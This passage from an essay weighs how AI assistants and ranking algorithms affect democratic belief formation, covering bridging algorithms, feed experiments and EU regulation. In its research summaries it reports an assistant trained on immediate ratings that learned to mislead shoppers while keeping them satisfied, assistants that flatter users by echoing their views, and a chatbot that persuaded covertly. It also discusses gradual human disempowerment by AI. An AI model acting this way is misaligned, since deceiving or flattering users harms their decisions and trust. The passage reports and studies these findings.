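Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that people can follow a leader to some extent without losing their independence. In one example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and deference raises two voters' accuracy from 55% to 60%, yet whether one voter is right still doesn't affect the probability that the other is. But the example depends on an odd pattern in which the two voters always agree when the leader is wrong and disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right. People who consult the same assistant have no obvious reason to behave like this.

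The figure of 99.9% is also an ideal that no real electorate reaches. Voters share evidence, language and assumptions, so their errors were correlated long before anyone had an assistant. For this reason, the encyclopedia entry rejects the idea that huge crowds are practically infallible. Copying therefore probably does less harm than the fall from 99.9% to 80% suggests. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that large groups can still find the right answer when votes are correlated, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. If 30% of voters always copied one assistant, the average covariance would not become small, and a million voters would do no better than 1,001.

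Flattery does less damage by Condorcet's standard than good advice from a single source. An assistant that only repeated each user's opinion would change no votes, so the majority would still be right 99.9% of the time. Habermas would have more reason to object, because people who feel surer of their opinions have less reason to listen to others.

### Do assistants make people think alike?

An assistant might also reduce the variety of opinion by learning from the people it advises. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this feedback could lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

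In their mathematical model, people repeatedly gather imperfect evidence about some quantity, such as the rate of a crime, and tell an assistant what they believe. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as new evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The outcome depends on this product:

number of people × assistant's trust in each person × each person's trust in the assistant

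Trust of 1 gives a reported belief full weight, and trust of 0.1 gives it a tenth of that. Everyone eventually learns the truth if the product is 1 or less, but becomes confident of a wrong value if it is more than 1. For 100 people, this happens once trust is just over 0.1 in each direction. New evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but the echo multiplies with every round, so chance errors from the early rounds eventually outweigh everything people observe later.

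The proof doesn't show how far from the truth people end up. It also assumes that they never talk to one another or realise that the assistant is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and skills that assistants learn without relying on human opinions, work against lock-in.

They also simulated the process with 100 agents, all run by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that had access to their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged towards one extreme. But copies of one model may converge more easily than people with different lives and interests.

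The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over roughly a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those concepts were.

Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model in all three cases the researchers could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

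These data are also an imperfect measure of belief, because people may raise a narrower range of moral subjects with a chatbot once they have learned what it is good for, without changing their minds about anything. The researchers cite earlier laboratory experiments that found a loss of variety in opinions, and other studies that found a similar loss in writing and creative ideas, but they consider the laboratory tasks unlike ordinary use. The case that assistants make ideas more alike is therefore stronger than the case that they lock a society into false beliefs.

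Greater agreement is not always a loss either. An assistant that drew people towards expert consensus would usually improve their beliefs. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories had this effect, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. Mill's concern is with cases where the consensus is wrong, as with the early advice against masks. A society in which almost everyone consults the same source may take longer to discover such errors.

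Competition between assistants would reduce this risk if they made different mistakes. In the voting example, if the 300 people split evenly between two assistants, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. But many brands don't guarantee independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The models' errors may overlap less on political questions. Even with this much overlap, some competition seems a good deal better than none.

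### What should a feed do for citizens?

For Habermas, it also matters whether people encounter one another's arguments. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) compares what news-selecting software would need to do under three models of democracy. One of these, the participatory model, includes republican ideas about active citizenship.

| Model | What citizens do | What a good recommender does | What is wrong with a filter bubble |
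|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Vote, and otherwise follow politics as much or as little as they like | Serves each reader's own interests and lets readers change the settings | Little, if the reader freely chose it |
| Participatory | Take an active part in public life | Represents all significant groups fairly and encourages involvement | Some people never learn what other groups think, though a bubble can help a marginalised group find its voice |
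| Deliberative | Test their opinions against other people's | Shows each reader views that challenge their own | It removes the disagreement that deliberation needs |

The same feed can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that people said they wanted, and it showed them fewer tweets from political opponents. That feed does well by the liberal standard, because it followed people's wishes, but badly by the deliberative one. Similarly, if a reader wants only celebrity news, a participatory recommender might slip in a story about the local council, which a liberal could regard as manipulation.

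None of the models supports ranking by engagement alone. Even under the liberal model, a recommender must reflect people's free choices, which clicks can misrepresent. The liberal model also treats the concentration of power over opinion in a few companies as a serious threat. However, Helberger was writing about news organisations, which often have editors and a public mission. Advertising-funded platforms have less reason to adopt these standards.

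All three models assume that citizens form their own political beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, uses the term epistemic agency for control over how one forms and revises one's beliefs. Someone whose opinions were shaped by a propagandist can still vote, but the vote expresses the propagandist's choice.

Coeckelbergh argues that, besides spreading particular errors, fake videos and false news may lead people to stop trusting their own eyes. People who can never be sure that a recording is real may leave it to experts and machines to decide what is true. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) adds that a model trained on old text and its own output could become outdated. Its answers might be true but less and less relevant to current politics.

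These arguments are mainly conceptual, and the evidence for some of the supposed causes is weak. For example, personalising messages made them little more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The argument about self-trust is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief. A voter who always defers to an assistant may vote well but contributes no independent judgement, which was the problem in the Condorcet example.

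### Who gave platforms the right to govern attention?

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that platforms and assistants govern people, because they make and enforce the rules by which people deal with one another. Lazar compares ordinary law to the banks of a river, which limit where the water can go, and a platform to the bonds between the water molecules, because every exchange on a platform takes a form that it allows. The platform can also adjust those forms for each person and change them for everyone at once. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's feed to reduce divisive political posts.

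Platforms can't avoid this role by staying neutral. In a companion lecture, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), Lazar imagines an authority that designs a community's language and can revise it at any time. Telling this authority not to interfere with speech would give it little guidance, since nobody could speak until it had made some choices. For the same reason, Lazar thinks platforms need a positive standard for good public communication, beyond respect for free expression.

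Good results are not enough to justify power of this kind. Lazar asks what someone uses power for, how they use it and who gave them the right to it. For example, Facebook's Oversight Board reviews some of the company's decisions about posts. Lazar finds many of its rulings reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority because the company created it unilaterally. Proper authority would have to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

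The same questions apply to assistants. Lazar argues that a company exercises power over users when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, because it decides what they can do with the model. The model exercises power too, since it has to apply written principles without human help, and these are often vague or conflicting. Most people would approve of a company using its power to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, but that doesn't settle whether the company should be able to set such rules alone.

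Democratic authorisation is hard to arrange, though. A platform with users in a hundred countries has no single electorate, and Lazar acknowledges that it is unclear which democracy should decide. A national government that took over choosing the objectives could also use that power against its critics.

### Misusing power and holding it without accountability

Two complaints about these companies need different evidence. The first is that they misuse their power over belief, for example by spreading falsehoods for profit. The second is that nobody should hold such power without being accountable for it, however they use it. A company that secretly adopted an objective that made its users better informed and less hostile would answer the first complaint but not the second.

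Sceptics rightly point out that the experiments on X's ranked feed and on hidden persuasion by a chatbot found only small effects on opinion. These results don't support the stronger versions of the first complaint, such as the claim that platforms control what people think.

Small effects also weaken the second complaint somewhat, because they suggest that these systems give their owners little power over opinion. But the experiments tested particular systems and instructions, not the most an owner could do. Open conversations built to persuade had much larger effects. Ranking also gives a company power over which politicians and newspapers find an audience, and surveys of readers' opinions don't measure that.

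Another objection is that newspapers and television channels have long had rich, unelected owners with political views. Anyone who objects to unaccountable power over attention should therefore object to these owners' power too, and republicans can consistently do so. But a newspaper's readers all see the same front page, so its rivals can point out any slant. A slant is much harder for outsiders to notice, let alone prove, when each person sees a different feed.

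The dispute also depends on how strictly one defines freedom. A strict republican wants to remove the possibility of arbitrary interference. Lazar thinks that is neither possible nor desirable, and aims instead to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. Evidence about how often and how effectively companies misuse their power therefore matters more to Lazar than to a strict republican. But Lazar would still object to a low-risk arrangement that gave the public no say, because it would treat people as subordinates and prevent them from shaping their common life.

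### Could people lose influence without anyone taking it?

People usually hold power accountable through elections and laws. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of these too, even if no AI system tried to seize power. In their account, institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. A state that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. If AI did most of the work and the state lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, that reason would weaken even if everyone kept the vote.

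Kulveit and colleagues see a similar safeguard in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such an ideology alive. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the one that held people's attention best. An engagement objective would therefore do more damage as the systems trained on it became more capable.

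In the milder version of this future, people might live comfortably in a growing economy but have less and less say in its direction. In the extreme version, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

One objection is that voters would notice they were losing power and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. That is possible, but their argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, and on governments failing to share the proceeds while voters can still make them do so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A society losing its jobs and influence might disrupt that progress. If Kulveit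 and colleagues are right, one early sign would be governments becoming less responsive to voters as they draw more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.

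## Which other objectives have been tried, and did they work?

Holding companies to account for their objectives would achieve little if nobody knew of better ones. Researchers and companies have tested several alternatives to engagement and approval. Some have reduced hostility or slowed the spread of false claims, but most of the effects are small, and the experiments on feeds included only volunteers.

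### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging means favouring content that people from opposed groups both approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

At first, X simply counted votes, and a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large group of like-minded raters could therefore push through a note that their opponents rejected. On 28 February 2022, X switched to a formula that predicts each rating:

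predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

According to *Community Notes by X*, an online guide to the method, a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In the formula, μ (mu) is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

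The software fits the values to all the ratings at once. It infers the scale from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, so the scale may also reflect divisions unrelated to party.

Whether a note appears depends only on the quality term, i_n, which must reach 0.40. A high rating from a lenient rater, or from someone who shares the note's viewpoint, is weak evidence that the note is good. The other terms account for that kind of approval, and i_n measures the approval that remains.

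Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Twenty people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
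| Note's quality (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Under the old rule | Appears | Doesn't appear |
| Under the formula | Doesn't appear | Appears |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for right-wing ones, which matches their ratings. Another hundred left-wing supporters would not raise the note's quality score in this example, because its viewpoint already explains their approval.

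The change seems to have made the volunteers less partisan. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after it. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who took part in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but they followed the division between the camps less closely. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but they scored only 160 notes, so the difference could be due to chance. X was also recruiting more contributors at the time, so the formula may not be the only cause of these changes.

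A high quality score shows agreement rather than truth, so the system would show a false note that both sides liked and withhold a true one that half the raters rejected. Still, the notes that appear seem reliable on at least some subjects. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

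### Do the notes arrive in time?

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) cites field studies that found the effect on both sides of politics, and experiments in which notes reduced belief in false claims.

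But notes are slow. According to figures that Bertani and colleagues cite, a note appears 26 hours after the post on average, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. If reposting keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts happen before a typical note arrives. A note that then cuts reposts by 46% prevents only about 2% of the total. The same note arriving after six hours would prevent 23%. Some notes arrive much sooner than the average, so the real effect is probably larger than 2%.

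Most notes are never shown publicly, and only about 13% of posts that receive a note display one. Among health notes, 87.9% never receive enough ratings for a verdict, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). The median wait was 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict.

Political falsehoods are especially hard for the system. In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard examined about the US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Slow rating may explain part of this, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites researchers who think the formula may be unable to deal with the most polarised content, perhaps by design. If one party's supporters believe a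 false claim and reject the correction, the correction will get a score like note A's, however well documented it is.

The notes also don't seem to teach people to post more carefully. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable drop in misleading posts by users after they were corrected.

### Notes written by AI

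Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while people continue to rate them. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% over the following year, with help from these programs. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that reached the public in June 2026, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time.

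The Community Writer drafts several notes with versions of Grok, one of which was further trained on Community Notes data, and uses another model to pick the note raters are most likely to find helpful. The program later deletes notes that are doing badly, which saves raters' time. Its objective is therefore approval from people who usually disagree with each other, so flattering one side doesn't help.

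Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X now has much more influence over which notes they can choose from. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built a rival program to check claims about the midterms, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. NewsGuard's results suggest that having more notes has not solved the problem with political claims.

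### Moving hostile posts up or down

Community Notes adds information to a post, whereas a bridging feed changes which posts people see. Piccardi and colleagues tested such a change on X without the company's help and published the results in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, their software moved posts that expressed hostility between the parties down some people's feeds and up other people's. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points cooler.

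This is good evidence that the ranking of hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would grow, last or fade as people got used to the new feed.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, longer experiment, which ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers gave 9,386 Americans either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A browser extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 items each platform sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added items before the person saw them.

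| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
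| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth. In standard deviations, the long-run rise is about 0.026 a year, so the rankings reversed only about one year of it.

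The effect was no larger than in Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment, although people had the new feeds for far longer. Stray and colleagues think users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their experiment probably measured the lasting effect. But the two experiments moved different posts, and Piccardi and colleagues concentrated on hostile ones.

The gap narrowed partly because people became warmer towards the other party and partly because they became cooler towards their own. They may have become more disenchanted with politics, but their general trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which fits a more hopeful interpretation.

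The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, all of which matter more than feelings towards a party. Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not measurably improve what they knew. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These two rankings added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds and may have displaced posts that people valued.

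The finding on polarization is tentative. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and this one was statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. They also received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. On the other hand, the study may have understated the effect, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effect could also be larger if a platform changed everyone's ranking, because constructive posts would reach more people and users might write more of them.

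### Ranking by users' own values

Stray and colleagues decided what counted as a better feed. A platform could instead let its users decide. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that ranks posts by the 19 values on Schwartz's scale. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system adds up the results:

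score = (weight of value 1 × its strength in the post) + … + (weight of value 19 × its strength in the post)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5, reputation −1 and the rest zero. A post about a friend's award for volunteering might express caring at strength 4, achievement at 4 and reputation at 1, for a score of 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. A boast about a promotion, with achievement at 6 and reputation at 5, would score 3 − 5 = −2. The feed would show the first post above the second, even if the boast was likely to get more replies.

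In a first experiment, 141 X users compared two rankings of posts from their own feeds, one by engagement and one by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-based ranking 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted. They recognised their own feed in 73% of trials if they had changed one slider, but in only about 62% if they had changed more. For people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06).

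The system therefore does roughly what users ask, but the experiments don't show that it makes anyone better off. Each participant used it in a single session, and nobody measured whether people would keep using it or whether it changed their beliefs. The system could only reorder posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected, so a user who wanted more posts about nature might find hardly any.

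A feed that ranks posts by the values users choose could become an echo chamber if people chose only values they already held. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranking posts by users' stated preferences similarly removed many posts from their political opponents. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value compared with other users, and adding posts that express different values but that a wide range of people appreciate. Both changes would override some of the user's choices to make the feed more varied.

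### Do people want to control their feeds?

Existing platforms offer few such controls. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a mock-up of TikTok with many more. Users could decide how much their searches, location or friends' activity should influence recommendations, and whether recent behaviour should count more than older habits. A diary showed how their actions had changed what they saw. The 19 people interviewed found that the features helped them understand and direct the recommendations. But the mock-up didn't run a real feed, so the study can't show whether people would keep adjusting the controls after the novelty wore off.

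The simplest control is a switch to chronological order. In a poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological and 44% algorithmic. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which reported on a YouGov poll in late August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it, which would be a preference shift. But the same figures would appear if people who already liked algorithmic feeds spent more time on them, and a single poll can't distinguish the two explanations.

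Turning off the ranking is also a crude way to improve a feed. On Facebook in 2020, it reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources.

### Judging an assistant's answer after the consequences

Developers could improve on immediate approval by asking users to judge an answer later, when they know how it turned out. Suppose a shopper asks whether a camera is waterproof, and the shop's description doesn't mention it. Half of all such cameras are. The assistant can guess "yes" or admit that it doesn't know, and the shopper rates its answer out of 5:

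| Answer | Rating at once | Average rating after using the camera in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses "yes" | 5 | 3 (half give 5, half give 1) |
| Admits it doesn't know | 4 | 4 |

Training on the first column rewards bluffing, while training on the second rewards honesty, even though the shopper never checks the answer against a key.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used a language model to simulate the consequences of an assistant's advice to shoppers, because waiting for real consequences would make training very slow. Raters saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before they judged the advice. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead shoppers about products while keeping them satisfied at first. The one trained on hindsight ratings gave more truthful advice, and in a test with human participants, its users made choices that suited them better.

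Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude offers some indirect support for this approach, because users gave low ratings once they showed signs of having acted against their own values.

Delayed ratings depend on consequences that somebody can observe or predict. A simulation can't reliably show how a pension will perform in twenty years, and it may repeat the assistant's own mistakes. Later judgement also doesn't protect a person whom the assistant has changed. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would rate the system that converted him highly in hindsight. Delayed ratings are therefore better at correcting answers that mislead people temporarily than answers that permanently change what they believe or want.

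### A statement that a divided group can endorse

An assistant can also serve a group instead of one user. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system's objective is to write a statement that people with different opinions will endorse.

The members of a small group write down their views on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model is similar to an ordinary preference model, but it predicts how each member would rank the drafts instead of learning one score for everybody. A simulated election combines these predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in response.

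Participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The researchers' analysis suggested that the revised statements took account of dissenting criticism while reflecting the majority's position, even though three members who love a draft can outvote two who hate it.

The human mediators were not trained professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine could replace a skilled mediator. A statement can also win wide support because it is vague. "The government should listen to young people" might satisfy everyone without settling the voting age. Participants dealt with the machine rather than with one another, so a group could endorse a well-written compromise without any member having to answer another's argument. This falls short of the open discussion Habermas had in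 mind.

Later work has applied a similar idea to Community Notes. Miller and colleagues describe Supernotes, a system that combines several proposed notes into a better one, though its designers tested it only with recruited participants. The Community Writer uses approval from raters with opposing views as a guide every day, and on a much larger scale. But it writes short factual corrections, which are easier to agree on than what the law should be.

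### Who decides what a better feed is?

All these systems replace the goal of keeping people's attention with somebody's idea of what is good for them or for society. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a panel of academics chose three of the rankings and the researchers chose the other two. Participants had agreed to the experiment, but a company that introduced the same rankings for everyone would probably not ask each user for consent.

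Choosing an objective involves political judgement even when the goal sounds harmless. Software that ranks posts expressing moral outrage lower may treat a gratuitous insult and a justified complaint about police violence the same way. Letting users choose the values partly solves this problem, but someone still has to list the values and decide which posts express them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that a platform or government could use their method to impose values on a population. They also warn that language models may reflect Western values more than others.

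Reducing polarization isn't always an improvement either. Stray and colleagues emphasise that disagreement is a normal part of democracy, and say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. Someone who feels colder towards a party because it tried to overturn an election has a good reason, and a feed that made them feel warmer by hiding that news would leave them worse informed.

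Affective polarization is also a proxy. Researchers measure it partly because they fear that hostility between parties leads to violence or weakens support for democratic rules. But Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence for that link, and their own rankings reduced polarization without measurably reducing support for partisan violence. If a company made low polarization its main objective, the easiest way to achieve it might be to show people no politics. A platform would do better to track several outcomes, including what people know, and to distrust a gain in one if others get worse.

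### Would companies accept the cost?

The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking held attention less well than the company might assume. It also weakens the argument that a less divisive feed must lose users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which ranking anti-democratic posts lower did not measurably reduce engagement.

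The pattern varied by ranking, however. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the idea behind Community Notes, reduced time spent on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms. Time spent is only a rough guide to revenue, and the experiment didn't measure how the changes would affect advertising.

Abandoning ranking altogether would reduce people's time on the platform far more. In the 2020 experiments, it fell by about a fifth. In September 2026, Instagram's head called a chronological feed "much worse" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). A bridging feed keeps most of the appeal of personalised ranking, so companies have less reason to resist it.

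Platforms may still resist changes that slightly reduce the time people spend on them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that platforms often use engagement to decide which changes to launch, and a few seconds per person add up across hundreds of millions of users. A company that gave up this time would bear the whole loss, while most of the benefit of a less hostile public would go to people outside the company, including those who never use its product. It would also risk losing users to any competitor that kept its old ranking.

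## Who may set the objective, and what does the law require?

A company that would lose money by adopting a better objective might still adopt one if the law required it. Most law on speech deals with particular items, such as a threat or a libel, but a feed can do harm without promoting anything illegal. The European Union has therefore begun to regulate ranking itself. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech may protect a platform's choice of ranking from government regulation.

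### What European law requires of a feed

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommender systems and why, along with any options users have to change those criteria. A platform can probably comply by stating in general terms that it considers what people watch and like, which is far less than X disclosed by publishing its weights.

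Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to work out someone's interests or behaviour, so a chronological feed would qualify. The company can still keep its usual ranking as the default, and it might make the alternative inconvenient to use. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve users' choices.

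Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the objective. Large services must regularly assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable steps to reduce them, one of which the Act lists as changing the recommender. But the Act doesn't define an acceptable objective or set a limit on harm to civic discourse, and each company writes the first assessment of its own service. A regulator would also struggle to prove such harm from the existing experiments, since most of them found little or no change in political attitudes.

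### Enforcement against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, none of which concerned ranking.

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. The changes it wanted included disabling infinite scroll and adapting the recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum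 at about $11 billion. In July the Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

Another finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns the objective itself. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on those that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition, which is close to what happened to Carla.

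The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This change is meant to protect mental health, but it could make political feeds more one-sided, as Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed was.

All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Officials have kept some of their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This secrecy is understandable, but it makes the regulator's evidence harder for outsiders to check.

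### When does European law ban manipulation?

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5, applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
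- Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Act's preamble adds that the ban can apply even if a company did not intend the harm. Even so, Carla's feed might fall outside the ban, because it ranks videos by viewing time and nobody set out to deceive her. The same defence could cover an assistant that learned from its users' ratings to flatter them.

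The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built to argue covertly about basic income would be more likely to meet the first condition. But a small change of opinion isn't clearly a decision or a significant harm. The preamble mainly refers to damage to people's health or finances, and it says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It does not cover systems that exploit someone's feeling bad about their weight on a particular evening. The Act also classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. These systems face extra duties but are not banned. A general assistant that voters happen to consult falls outside this category because it is not intended to influence their votes.

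### Do the platform rules cover assistants?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation, including assessing risks to elections and to users' mental well-being.

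It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. The Act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. If it is, OpenAI would have to consider whether training on users' approval creates risks to civic discourse. Otherwise, its assessment might cover how ChatGPT selects and cites websites but leave out much of the chatbot's flattery.

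### Two European proposals

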